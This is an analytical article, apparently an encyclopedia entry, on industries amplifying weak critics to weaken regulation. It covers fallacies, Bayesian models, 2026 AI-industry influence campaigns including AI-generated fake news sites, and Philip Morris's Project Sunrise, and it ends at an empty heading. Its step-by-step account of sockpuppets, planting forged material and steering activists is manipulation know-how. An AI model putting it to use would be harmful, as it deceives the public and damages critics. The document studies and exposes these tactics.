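# Amplifying weak criticism as a tactic against technology regulation

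## What it means to amplify weak criticism

Amplifying weak criticism is a tactic in disputes over regulation in which an industry, or someone working on its behalf, helps its least convincing opponents become its best known. Suppose a company sells home batteries and a government proposes a fire-safety rule for them. An engineer has published tests in which the casing failed at high temperatures. A man with a video channel tells his followers that the batteries emit rays that control people's dreams. The company can answer the engineer, but it would have to run its own tests and might lose the argument. Or it can make the man famous by putting out a press release rebutting him, paying people to spread his clips, and suggesting him to television producers who need an opponent of the battery for a debate. If this works, much of the public will first hear of the fire-safety rule from him, and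 the engineer will have to begin interviews by distancing herself from his claims.

The man in this example is a weak critic, meaning someone whose arguments, conduct or associations make the criticism easy to dismiss. A weak critic can still be right. He may also have noticed that the casing fails, and a careful chemist who once went to prison for fraud would be a weak critic too, however good her chemistry. A weak claim is a charge that the industry can refute quickly, even if a respected scientist makes it. Amplification means funding, publicizing or otherwise drawing attention to a critic or a claim so that more people encounter it.

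### Four forms of the tactic

In the most elaborate form of this tactic, a company or its contractor invents a critic by hiring an actor or running a sockpuppet (an account under a false identity) to post absurd or menacing versions of what real critics believe. A suspected example is a fake "AI doomer" account from 2026. "Doomer" is a usually hostile name for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

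Funding or boosting an existing critic takes less effort than creating one, because someone sincere is already doing the work. The man with the video channel does not have to know who buys the advertisements for his clips. This makes the tactic hard to investigate, because he will truthfully deny working for the battery company, and the evidence has to come from whoever paid.

An industry can also get its serious critics to make weak claims or demands, either by steering or by planting. Steering means leading critics towards a claim or demand that is easy to refute or harmless to the industry. For example, a friendly newcomer at the engineer's campaign meetings might argue week after week for a nationwide ban on all batteries, including those in hearing aids, until the campaign adopts it. Planting means giving critics false material in order to expose it later. Someone might send the engineer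 a forged test report with frightening numbers, and the company would then prove the forgery the morning after she published it.

The last form is selection, in which the company chooses to answer the weakest of its existing critics. It does this without paying or deceiving anyone. Its spokesman goes on air to answer the claim that batteries affect dreams, and correctly explains that they do not.

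### The weak man and nutpicking

The spokesman may be using what philosophers who study argument call a weak man. This is a form of the straw man, which is usually defined as misstating an opponent's view and then refuting the misstatement. Talisse and Aikin (2006) identified the weak man form in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. The arguer accurately states a poor argument that someone on the other side really made, refutes it, and treats the whole side as beaten. Aikin and Casey (2011), in *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men*, added the hollow man, in which the arguer makes up both the opponent and the argument, often with a phrase such as "some people want".

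These fallacies closely match the industrial tactic. Selecting a weak critic to amplify is a form of weak man, and inventing one is a form of hollow man, although the invented critic has a name, a photograph and a posting history, which a vague reference to "some people" lacks. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) define the whole family of fallacies in terms of "constructing or selecting" weak versions of the other side's arguments, and both verbs could apply to critics as well.

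The fault in selection is less obvious. *The weak man*, a post on The Non Sequitur, a blog about bad arguments, offers two answers. The first is that refuting a weak argument is a fallacy only if the arguer claims to have defeated a stronger one, since plenty of real people make bad arguments and somebody has to refute them. The second is that the fault lies in a switch at the end, when the arguer treats the weak argument's defeat as the strong one's. In practice, the two answers are nearly the same. A spokesman who tells worried customers that the batteries emit no rays has done nothing wrong, and a public health agency would have to tell them the same thing. He commits the fallacy when he adds that the fire-safety rule therefore rests on superstition.

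But he may not need to add it. A straw man usually fools the audience, seldom the person whose view it distorts, and it works best when that person is not there to reply. If viewers have only ever seen the man with the video channel, they can make the switch themselves. So a company can get the full benefit of a weak man without publishing a fallacious sentence, and anyone who searched its statements for bad reasoning would find none.

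Nutpicking is a cruder relative that concerns people more than arguments. It means presenting the most extreme members of a group as typical of it. The blogger Kevin Drum announced the word in August 2006, in Washington Monthly's *Nutpicking*, after a contest among his readers. Drum had in mind writers who searched the open comment threads of blogs for a few deranged remarks and presented them as proof that liberals were mad. An online entry on the word's history, *Nutpicking (nut + nitpicking/cherry-picking)*, gives the example of a reporter who goes to a rally of hundreds and films the only sign with a swastika on it.

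Drum thought the practice refuted itself, because if a few anonymous commenters are the best evidence of madness anyone can find, the madness cannot be very widespread. The reasoning is sound, and it helps a reader who knows where the quotations came from, but a television viewer who sees one sign can't tell how many others there were. Still, nutpicking implies a claim about how common a view is, and someone who was at the rally could check that claim by counting the signs.

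Unlike the tactic's other forms, selection and nutpicking need neither secrecy nor money. Outsiders can usually judge them from public information about which critics were available and which one the company chose to answer. The company's motive is harder to determine, since it may answer the loudest critic just because he is the loudest.

### Manufactured doubt, astroturfing and smears

Amplifying weak criticism is easy to confuse with three better-known practices. The first is manufactured doubt, which means funding and promoting science that favours an industry to make a harm look less certain than it is. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) described a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries followed over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The industries pushed biased research, then told the press that there was not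 yet enough evidence to act. Casper and colleagues printed three quotations that sound alike, without names, and invited readers to guess which debate each came from. One was from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill. But honest people also ask for more evidence, and Casper and colleagues caution against jumping to conclusions from quotations out of context.

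Amplifying weak criticism means drawing attention to critics who do not sound credible, which damages the reputation of anyone who presents evidence of a risk. It differs from manufactured doubt, which uses people who sound credible to question the evidence itself. A company can do both, telling scientists that the risk is unproven and everyone else that only cranks believe in it.

Astroturfing is paid activity made to look like spontaneous public opinion, usually to fake support. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors the AI industry, reported an example in Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026). The accounts promoted the chipmaker Nvidia, defended Huang, its chief executive, and attacked limits on chip exports. Johnston traced them to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Whoever ran those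 accounts wanted readers to agree with them, whereas someone running a sockpuppet that poses as a weak critic wants readers to believe the critic is real and be repelled by the posts.

For the same reason, a fake critic is not by itself a sign of the tactic. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users posed as Americans of various backgrounds and generated posts against US data centres. These fake critics of the AI industry apparently hoped to persuade readers. Distinguishing such posts from the tactic means judging whether the writer wanted to convince readers or repel them, which is difficult because clumsy propaganda can look much like deliberate self-parody.

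Smearing targets a strong critic. After Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her 1962 book on pesticides, the chemical industry ran a large publicity campaign against her methods and findings rather than drawing attention to a weaker opponent of pesticides. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) describes a recent example. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received a request for comment from a reporter called Michael Chen. Johnston could find no trace of such a reporter, and Chen's publication was an AI-generated news site that carried articles attacking critics of the AI industry. Smearing and planting both make a strong critic look weak, but planting does so by getting the critic to publish a forged report, while the victim of a smear has said nothing foolish.

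### Four grades of proof

Accusations of this kind are easy to make. An industry that has secretly promoted its weakest critics will hide the fact, and outsiders may not be able to tell it from an industry whose prominent critics happen to be weak. The strength of an accusation therefore depends largely on the evidence. The strongest evidence is an internal document or an admission, followed by a traced payment or account, a set of circumstantial links, and an inference from who benefits.

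Internal documents are rare and usually surface late; the leading example is the tobacco company Philip Morris's plans for dealing with the anti-smoking movement. Admissions sometimes come sooner. In the spring of 2026, when agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video, a marketing agency invited the journalist Taylor Lorenz to join a paid campaign about the dangers of Chinese AI. The client was Build American AI, a dark-money group (a US nonprofit that spends on politics without having to name its donors). According to the newsletter Obsolete, which quotes Lorenz's article in *WIRED*, an agency employee said the aim was to shift public debate by framing China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. This was ordinary astroturfing, but the admission meant that no one had to guess at its purpose. Admissions can also be disputed, and their weight depends on whether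 the person making them was in a position to know. Build American AI's executive director later referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI denied it.

A traced payment or account connects a particular act to a particular payer, but one investigation often mixes this grade of evidence with weaker ones. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) concerns more than 80 influencers who linked to articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post carried a label that disclosed it as an advertisement and named Build American AI. For the campaign as a whole, the article describes the influencers only as "likely" paid, so the phrase "80 paid influencers" would overstate the evidence for most of them.

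Circumstantial links are based on timing, shared staff, shared funders and similar wording. Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. Each line spiked just after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 170 million views. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. This suggests coordination, but roughly the same pattern would appear without it, since a post that famous would set off sincere opponents all at once. Johnston acknowledged that commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily, including a few on the left. Johnston selected accounts because they were pushing these arguments, so the count cannot show what share of the whole backlash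 had industry connections.

The inference from benefit is at the bottom of the scale. It concludes that a group must be behind something because the group gains from it. Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that President Trump called AI risk a hoax one Monday in September 2026 and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. The question is reasonable, but as an argument it works only if every other explanation fails, including the possibility that some of them mean what they say. Opponents of the industry reason in the same way when they see a ridiculous critic of AI and conclude that an AI company must have planted him. Companies gain from many events they did not cause, so knowing who gains does little more than help an investigator decide whose payments to examine first.

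### Intent, execution and effect

Even good evidence may answer a different question from the one at issue. The industry's intent to promote weak critics is one question, whether anyone did promote them is another, and whether this changed what the public or legislators thought of the serious critics is a third. An internal plan is evidence of intent, but companies draw up many plans that they never carry out. A traced account is evidence that someone promoted weak critics, but it may not show whether the industry meant to.

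Johnston found, for example, that Build American AI was paying a contractor which used the AI-generated news site. Its sister organisation, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors. Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the site, which an outside vendor had apparently used, and that it had ended the relationship. That may be true, or the vendor may have been hired so that the client could deny knowledge. The payment is consistent with both explanations, and outsiders seldom see the instructions between client and vendor that would show which is right.

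Showing that the tactic worked requires different evidence, such as polls, experiments or votes. Johnston judged that the September backlash was working "in many ways", and pointed to the White House, which had begun to repeat its themes. That shows the themes had spread, but not that they had changed anyone's mind. Johnston also noted that in the same weeks, polling found public attention to AI rising faster than it had all year, and many lawmakers called for regulation. Harm to a cause also doesn't prove that anyone plotted against it. Even if the man with the video channel had found his millions of viewers without the battery company's help, the engineer would still be answering questions about dreams.

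## Why a weak critic could help an industry: two models

The official who has to decide on the battery rule cannot test the casings herself, so she depends on what critics tell her. A ridiculous critic could affect her in two ways. She may come to believe that people who campaign against batteries would raise the alarm whatever the facts, and stop listening to the engineer too. Or she may reason that if there were a better case against the batteries than the one about dreams, she would have heard it by now. Economists have modelled something close to the first effect, and psychologists have modelled the second.

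### Doubt about the messenger

Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020), in *Merchants of Doubt*, describe a game with three players: a policymaker, a campaign group and a firm. A product does either minor or serious harm, and serious harm calls for a stricter rule. The campaign group knows how serious the harm is, but the policymaker, who wants the rule to fit the harm, does not. Everyone knows the firm wants the weakest rule it can get, ideally none, so nobody believes what it says about the harm.

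The group can inform the policymaker only by lobbying, which costs it money, and it always wants a stricter rule than she does. A moderate group wants only a slightly stricter rule, so it lobbies only when the harm is serious. A radical group wants a much stricter rule, so it lobbies whether the harm is serious or minor. Even when the radical group is right that the harm is serious, the policymaker learns nothing from its lobbying, because it would have lobbied over a minor harm too.

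Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon added a fixed cost of acting to an older model of lobbying. This is the cost of drafting a rule, answering comments on it and defending the analysis, which officials must do however strict the rule is. The policymaker's loss is the square of the gap between the rule she sets and the strictness that the harm calls for, plus the fixed cost if she acts. Minor harm calls for strictness L, serious harm calls for a higher strictness H, and the fixed cost is F. When F lies between L² and H², she would act on a harm she knew to be serious and ignore one she knew to be minor. If she is unsure, she acts only when she puts the chance of serious harm above (√F − L)/(H − L). With L = 1, H = 3 and F = 4, that threshold is 0.5. The firm can therefore prevent regulation by keeping her estimate below the threshold, without convincing her that its product is safe.

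A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates how doubt about the group can do this. Let p be the chance of serious harm before anyone speaks, and q the chance that the group is radical. A moderate group raises the alarm only if the harm is real, and a radical one always does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of harm once the alarm has sounded:

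P(harm | alarm) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 0.3, 30 of every 100 products are harmful. If q is 0.1, the policymaker can expect alarms over all 30 and over 7 of the 70 others. Since 30 of these 37 alarms are true, an alarm raises her estimate to 0.81 and she acts. If q is 0.6 instead, with the same product and the same evidence, she can expect 42 false alarms beside the 30 true ones. An alarm then raises her estimate only to 0.42, below the threshold of 0.5, and she does nothing.

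### Two routes to doubt

If the firm simply announces that the group is radical, the policymaker has no reason to believe it, because the firm would say so whether or not it was true. The firm can instead fund an investigation into the group's motives. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon give the example of a firm that hires a hacker to break into a climate scientist's email and then interprets the contents in the worst possible light. The firm can rig the investigation, but it must commit to publishing the result, and the policymaker knows how it is rigged. This is an example of Bayesian persuasion, in which someone chooses what evidence an observer will see and the observer draws the correct conclusions from it.

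In their example, the policymaker starts with q at 0.1. The investigation always labels a radical group radical, but it also gives that label to a moderate group half the time. She discounts the verdict accordingly, so "radical" raises her estimate only to 0.18. With the invented numbers above, that is too little, because she stops acting on the alarm only when q reaches about 0.43. The firm does better with less rigging. If the investigation mislabels a moderate group only 15% of the time, a verdict of "radical" raises q to 0.43, and she drops the rule. This happens 23% of the time. Otherwise the investigation clears the group, and if the group then lobbies, the firm faces the strictest rule of all. Even with that risk, the firm's expected burden, measured as the square of the rule's strictness, falls from 2.54 to 2.07.

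The other route is a think tank that openly favours business but leaves people unsure whether it is moderate or radical. A moderate think tank lobbies against the rule only when the harm is minor, while a radical one always does. When the group and the think tank both lobby, the policymaker knows that one of them is radical but not which. The firm wants a think tank just moderate enough to influence the policymaker. In the same illustration, the firm does best when the think tank has a 0.23 probability of being radical, and the think tank then blocks the rule as often as the investigation would. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon think a firm could do this by funding a think tank with a mixed staff. They point to the American Enterprise Institute, where one fellow had written in favour of carbon taxes and another thought climate activists were in thrall to a secular religion. Because a think tank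 cannot quickly replace its fellows, the policymaker does not have to trust the firm to publish a verdict it dislikes.

Doubt helps the firm only when the cost of acting and the policymaker's beliefs fall in a middle range. If the cost is so low that she would regulate even a minor harm, or if she already thinks serious harm likely enough to act without hearing from anyone, the firm gains nothing. If the cost is so high that she would never act, or if she already distrusts the group, the firm doesn't need to create doubt. When serious harm calls for more than twice the strictness of minor harm and F is below a quarter of H², the investigation helps the firm only if she already has some suspicion of the group. Among groups that can still influence her, the illustration suggests that doubt is more valuable against a less trusted group. If q starts at 0.4 instead of 0.1, the best investigation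 cuts the firm's expected burden from 2.40 to 0.18, because a little more doubt is enough. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon remark that doubt is more valuable against a widely trusted group, which is true by comparison with a group she already ignores.

*Merchants of Doubt*, an earlier working paper by Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2016), reported that a think tank benefits the firm even when the policymaker has no fixed cost of acting, and that the investigation leaves the policymaker worse off. The published article reversed both findings, and the reversals look right. Without a fixed cost, better information makes the rule vary more with the harm, which hurts a firm whose costs rise faster than the rule's strictness. And a policymaker who correctly discounts an extra piece of evidence cannot lose from it on average. The public can still lose if only the policymaker bears the fixed cost. In the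 illustration, the average squared gap between the actual rule and the rule appropriate to the harm then rises from 0.86 to 1.33.

This game has no weak critic. The investigation is closer to a smear, and one of the cases that prompted the model was a smear. In 1996, the *Wall Street Journal* published a charge that the climate scientist Ben Santer had altered a UN report to deceive policymakers, when he had edited his chapter in response to reviewers. Extending the model to the man with the video channel requires two more assumptions. The official must treat battery critics as one group, so that what she learns about him changes her estimate of the engineer. She also must not know that the company is behind his fame.

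Covert amplification should be more powerful than anything in the model, for as long as it stays covert. In the published game, she knows what the firm is doing, so her estimate of q, averaged over the possible verdicts, has to stay at 0.1. The firm can therefore push it to 0.6 at most one time in six. But if she thinks the critic became famous on his own, the firm can raise her estimate every time it tries.

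### What listeners infer from silence

Distrust of a group can at most cancel the effect of its alarm. Even if the official were certain that the group was radical, her estimate would return to 0.3, where it would have been if nobody had spoken. The reasoning from silence can lower it further.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, analysed damning with faint praise. A pupil applies to study mathematics, and his maths teacher writes only that he is polite and punctual. Most readers would think less of the pupil, even though both are good qualities and, on a simple reading of Bayes' rule, evidence in someone's favour can never count against him. Harris and colleagues' explanation is that the reader also learns that the teacher had nothing to say about his mathematics. Similarly, if a railway timetable lists every stop and Oxford is missing, the reader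 can infer that the train does not stop there. How much weight an omission carries depends on how complete the reader expects the source to be.

*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) reports an experiment with 95 Cardiff students, who rated an applicant, read a reference and rated him again. When his maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, his ratings fell. When a tutor who met him once a term wrote the same thing, the ratings did not reliably change. When the teacher first praised his mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised his ratings.

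The same reasoning applies to weak criticism. Let s be the chance that a strong argument against the product exists, and r the chance that the listener would have heard it if it did. If she has heard only weak arguments, then

P(strong | only weak heard) = s(1 − r) / (s(1 − r) + 1 − s)

Suppose a strong argument exists in 50 of 100 disputes, so that s = 0.5. If r is 0.9, the strong argument gets through in 45 of those 50 disputes and not in the other 5. A listener who has heard only weak arguments is in one of those 5 disputes or one of the 50 where no strong argument exists, so she estimates the chance that one exists at 5 in 55, or 0.09. If r is 0.3, the strong argument fails to get through in 35 disputes, and her estimate is 35 in 85, or 0.41, because she has less reason to expect that she would have heard a strong argument if there were one.

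Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found this pattern in a game with 723 participants. They had to judge whether the average length of five hidden sticks was more or less than five inches. A contestant with a known stake in the answer could reveal one stick. A six-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer", but if the contestant wanted that verdict, it also suggests that they had nothing longer to show. Before judging, participants said which stick they thought a contestant would show. Among the roughly two-thirds who expected the most favourable stick, a weak one moved the average judgement against the contestant, to 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the rest, the average stayed at 50. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention.

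The tactic relies on listeners overestimating r. Suppose an industry crowds out its strong critics until r is 0.3, while the public still assumes it is 0.9. Someone who has heard only weak arguments will then put the probability that a strong one exists at 0.09, when the correct figure is 0.41. Across all 100 disputes, including the 15 in which the strong argument gets through, the average belief that a strong argument exists drops from 0.5 to 0.23. If the audience knew the true r, that average would stay at 0.5, and crowding out strong critics would gain the industry nothing on average.

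But people may not reason about silence at all. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers. After they made an early guess, a computer showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, but not all of those on the other side. Participants knew this rule, so they could have corrected for the missing numbers. Many just averaged the numbers on the screen, and a simple reminder about the unseen numbers cut this neglect by about half.

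This can either hurt or help an industry. A viewer who never thinks about missing arguments will not conclude from the man's talk of dreams that no better argument exists. But that viewer will probably take him for a typical critic of batteries, which raises q. The inference from silence works only if viewers wonder where the strong arguments are but not whether someone is keeping them off the air. It is unclear how many people would wonder about the first and not the second.

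### Where the tactic should work and where it should fail

An industry would want a different kind of weak critic under each model. To raise q, it wants someone who would obviously raise the alarm about anything, such as a crank. The inference from silence depends on a speaker who would know the best argument and want to use it, like the maths teacher. People wouldn't expect that of a crank unless he had been presented to them as the country's leading critic of batteries, for example by a television host. Otherwise the industry would do better with a weak claim from a respected critic, which is what steering and planting produce. Neither formula depends on whether the weak critic is sincere, so boosting a real one should work as well as inventing one, and should be safer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which models industry influence on research, similarly argues that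 sharing existing favourable results costs less and carries much less risk than producing new ones.

An audience that can tell critics apart should be hard to fool. If the official forms a separate opinion of each critic, the man's absurdity raises q only for him, and the engineer's alarm still takes the official to 0.81. The engineer may even look better beside him. *The Radical Flank Revisited* describes this as a positive radical flank effect, in which extreme activists make moderate ones seem more reasonable. So the tactic should work worst on specialists and best on people who see only a brief news report about the subject.

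The tactic should also fail where strong critics are heard. Once the official has read the engineer's tests, she no longer has to guess whether a strong argument exists, so adding a weak one should do little damage, as with the pupil who was both clever and punctual. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives a reason to expect this when both sides have access. In its example, an oil lobby and an environmental group each commission expert reports for the same politician. Because their aims are directly opposed, neither withholds information that could change the decision. This protects a politician who hears both sides, but not a public that hears only the critics whom producers and algorithms select.

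Discrediting the critics should achieve little where people already think serious harm is likely. If p is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the official acts even when she is certain that the group is radical. A cheaper rule also makes discrediting the critics less effective, because it lowers the threshold.

Researchers can tell the two mechanisms apart by comparing people who have heard a weak critic with people who have heard no critic. If the mechanism is distrust, the first group should trust other critics less but be no less worried about the product than the second. If the first group is less worried, they are probably reasoning from silence.

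Exposure should undo most of the damage, though not always all of it. Once the official learns that the company paid for the man's fame, she no longer treats him as evidence of what battery critics are like, and q goes back to 0.1. Her inference from silence is only partly reversed. Learning that r was 0.3 and not 0.9 raises her estimate from 0.09 to 0.41, which is still below the 0.5 she started with, because she has yet to hear a strong argument. She may also ask why the company promoted him. If companies crowd out critics three times as often when a strong argument exists as when none does, her estimate rises to 0.68, and the tactic has backfired. That ratio is a guess, and a company might promote a crank just because it is cheap. Suspicion can also spread too far. If the public comes to assume that every industry silences its best critics, people will no longer treat silence as evidence,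 and a company whose product is safe can no longer point to the weakness of the case against it.

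## Tobacco: Philip Morris and the anti-smoking movement

American tobacco companies are among the few companies that have had to disclose their plans to discredit critics. In the 1990s, state governments sued them to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the lawsuits forced the companies to publish their internal papers. By 2005, anyone could search about seven million of these documents in an online archive at the University of California, San Francisco.

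The archive has gaps and is poorly indexed, and the companies may have destroyed or hidden some papers. From 1998, executives also knew that outsiders might one day read what they wrote. Philip Morris's main plan for dealing with the anti-smoking movement began in 1995 and was supposed to last until 2006, but the documents that mention it by name stop in 2000. The company may have dropped the plan then, or its staff may have stopped writing about it.

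### Project Sunrise

In 1995, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, was facing state lawsuits against the tobacco industry, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering whether to regulate nicotine as a drug. But Ellen Merlo, the company's vice president of corporate affairs, apparently told colleagues that year that the declining social acceptability of smoking might be the biggest challenge. Her department responded with Project Sunrise, in which staff imagined several ways American politics and society might develop by 2006 and derived seven strategies from them. One of these, Fair Play, was a plan to weaken the anti-smoking movement, whose members the staff called "the antis".

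Joshua Slavitt, a policy director at Philip Morris, argued in a 1996 memo that fast growth had made the anti-smoking movement feel invincible, and that it might not notice if the industry and its allies tried to deepen its internal quarrels, such as the one between people who cared most about marketing to children and people who wanted to protect everyone from smoke. Slavitt recommended gathering intelligence on anti-smoking groups, befriending the moderate ones, cutting the movement's funding and damaging its credibility. In another 1996 document, quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise*, company strategists proposed to "position antis as extremists" to damage the movement's credibility.

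Slavitt thought teenage smoking offered the best opportunity. Philip Morris could offer money or a partnership to local groups that wanted stricter laws against selling cigarettes to minors. The company could advertise the partnership if a group accepted, or question the group's real agenda if it refused. Researchers have since found that such laws do not reduce teenage smoking and that they benefit the industry. The offer therefore also steered campaigners towards a demand that would do the company little harm.

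An unsigned memo described how to respond to campaigners who attacked such a partnership. Company staff would first do "gotcha research", collecting the campaigners' past statements about sales to minors. If the campaigners then called the proposed law weak, the company would quote their earlier requests for measures that the law already contained.

In 1991, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, had already advised companies to provoke campaigners into criticizing the industry's youth programmes, so that the media would notice how extreme the campaigners were. Steve Parrish, a senior vice president at Philip Morris, later told colleagues that the company wanted people to see its opponents as prohibitionists, but that just saying so "lacks credibility". He said the company would do better to offer "reasonable solutions" and let its opponents reveal their prohibitionism through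 their reactions.

Parrish's solution resembles the rigged investigation in Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model. A group that wanted to ban cigarettes would certainly refuse the company's offer, but so would many moderate groups, because a health charity risks its reputation by taking a cigarette maker's money. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence that a group is radical, and the plan would work best on people who did not think about why a health charity might refuse.

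Philip Morris carried out parts of the plan. Between 1997 and 1999, its consultants compiled information on anti-smoking groups' leaders, funding, tax status and priorities, and its staff put this into a searchable database called Common Ground. In 1999, the company's regional directors contacted local offices of the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society. They were turned down in Ohio, but headquarters heard that others were quite willing to talk. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a major funder of anti-smoking work, refused to meet with the company.

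In 1998, Philip Morris came closer to the split it wanted when the national office of 4-H, a youth organisation, accepted its help with an anti-smoking programme. Anti-smoking groups objected, and many state and local 4-H clubs turned the programme down. The following year, the president of another youth organisation that Philip Morris funded defended the national office in a piece titled "Philip Morris, Yes! Campaign for Tobacco Free Kids, No!", published in a newspaper for youth workers. The company's staff concluded from the dispute that they should approach local groups first, because critics would find that harder to detect.

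The attack on the movement's funding had little traceable effect. In 1996, a congressman urged the tax authorities to investigate the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and a member of the Sunrise team later spoke as if Philip Morris had been behind the request. But by 1997, the company's consultants doubted that they could persuade Congress to cut funding for anti-smoking programmes.

Sunrise came closest to amplifying weak criticism in 1998, when Philip Morris created a communications team to direct media attention to "extremist" anti-smoking organisations. The team planned to find out which of the movement's demands the public considered extreme and which stereotypes the company could exploit. Friendly taxpayers' and smokers' groups would then spread the message, using materials and training from the company. Most of the team's surviving documents are plans. The archive also holds several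 articles on the campaigners' supposed extremism and poor research, which the company seems to have written for newspapers to print under other people's names. Apparently no American newspaper had printed any of them by 2005, but one in San Antonio did print a similar piece by the National Smokers' Alliance, a group that a public relations firm had created for Philip Morris.

An "extremist" in these plans could be a strong critic. No known document defines "moderate", but the company's staff seem to have used it for groups that worked on teenage smoking and did not challenge the industry. By that standard, a careful scientist with good evidence for banning smoking in offices could easily have counted as an extremist, and to that extent Sunrise was a plan to make strong critics look weak.

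The share of Americans with a favourable view of Philip Morris rose from 23% in 1999 to 39% a year later, and from 19% to 45% among people aged 18 to 34. By January 2004, 58% thought that tobacco companies behaved more responsibly than they once had. Sunrise may have contributed to this improvement, but the company was also spending heavily on its image in other ways. And these polls didn't measure opinion of the company's critics, which Fair Play was meant to change.

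In 2003, Philip Morris formed the alliance with moderates that its planners had wanted. Its partner was the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the group whose taxes the congressman had wanted investigated. The two sides reportedly negotiated terms for a bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco. Philip Morris publicly called its support a "partnership", which dismayed the campaign. The bill failed, but Congress passed a similar law in 2009, again with the company's support. Someone who distrusts Philip Morris can see this as the successful capture of a moderate group, but the law also gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, one of the threats that had led the company to start Sunrise.

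### Ronald Duchin's four types

In 1991, several years before Sunrise, the consultant Ronald Duchin described a similar way of dividing a movement in a talk to the National Cattlemen's Association titled "Take an Activist Apart and What do You Have?" His Washington firm, Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, advised companies on activists. A cattle industry magazine reported the talk that June, and Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, later reprinted excerpts.

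Duchin sorted activists into four types, as Carter (2002) recounts in *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin*. Radicals want to change the whole system, idealists act out of altruism, realists accept gradual change within the system, and opportunists want power, success or fame. Duchin advised industries to isolate the radicals, turn the idealists into realists by gently persuading them that their campaign is hurting somebody, and then draw the realists into a compromise. After that, he said, "the credibility of the radicals will be lost", and the opportunists will be content with a partial victory.

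In the dispute over home batteries, the company might agree with some of the engineer's more patient colleagues on a voluntary warning label. It would tell her idealistic volunteers that the fire-safety rule would make batteries too expensive for poor families. If the engineer kept demanding the rule, she would now seem unreasonable, even though her tests were as good as before.

Duchin's method is almost the reverse of making a crank famous. He told industries to give the realists the highest priority, so that sensible critics gain attention and the radicals lose influence because their allies desert them. A crank can damage the engineer only if the public sees all battery critics as one group, but Duchin and the planners of Sunrise wanted the public to distinguish moderates from radicals. That should make the moderates more credible, as in a positive radical flank effect. It helps an industry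 only if the industry can accept what the moderates ask for, and laws against selling cigarettes to children met that condition.

Philip Morris employed Duchin's firm. In 1992, it asked the firm to look into three prominent health campaigners. Its list of expenses for 1993 includes $85,500 for Jack Mongoven, one of the firm's founders, with a note that he investigated activist groups and that Kraft General Foods, Philip Morris's food business, used most of his services. Mongoven also wrote papers for Philip Morris on indoor air quality and later on the World Health Organization's planned tobacco treaty. Duchin worked mostly for a competitor, RJ Reynolds, which was paying the firm $14,000 a month at the end of 1994.

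The evidence that Philip Morris used the four types is much weaker. Slavitt's list of the consultants who would supply information on anti-smoking groups for Sunrise did not include Duchin's firm. The company planned to rank the groups on a single scale from "moderate" to "extreme", which has no categories for idealists or opportunists. Ellis Woodward, the company's director of issues management, came closest to Duchin's scheme in a talk to the board of directors. He said that campaigners' motives ranged from altruism to greed, and that the company would divide them by motive.

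This sounds like Duchin, but Woodward could have thought of it without him. The four types also circulated among consultants. The New Republic's *WikiLeaks Reveals One Company's Silly Strategy to Silence Anti-Keystone Activists* describes a leaked presentation by another firm, Stratfor, that sorted opponents of Canadian oil extraction under the same four names. The oil company Suncor, whose name appears in the presentation, said it had never hired Stratfor. The payments show that Philip Morris bought advice from Duchin's firm, but the evidence linking his method to Sunrise is circumstantial.

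Duchin told people that Carter's account was "almost totally untrue" and that the firm had not worked for tobacco companies for quite some time. The documents refute the first claim, but the second may well be true. In 2002, Carter believed the firm was still working for Philip Morris against the treaty, but the documents from that work end in mid-1999. The only later sign Carter found was that one of the firm's analysts attended a public hearing on the treaty in March 2000.

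The firm got some of its information from people who posed as concerned citizens or freelance journalists. *Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman and Winstanley, 2019) reports that tobacco companies used similar methods against two campaign groups in the 1990s. The companies sent public relations consultants to spy on the groups' meetings and illegally recorded some of what was said. In these accounts, the spies only collected information and did not encourage anyone to act foolishly.

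### Think. Don't Smoke

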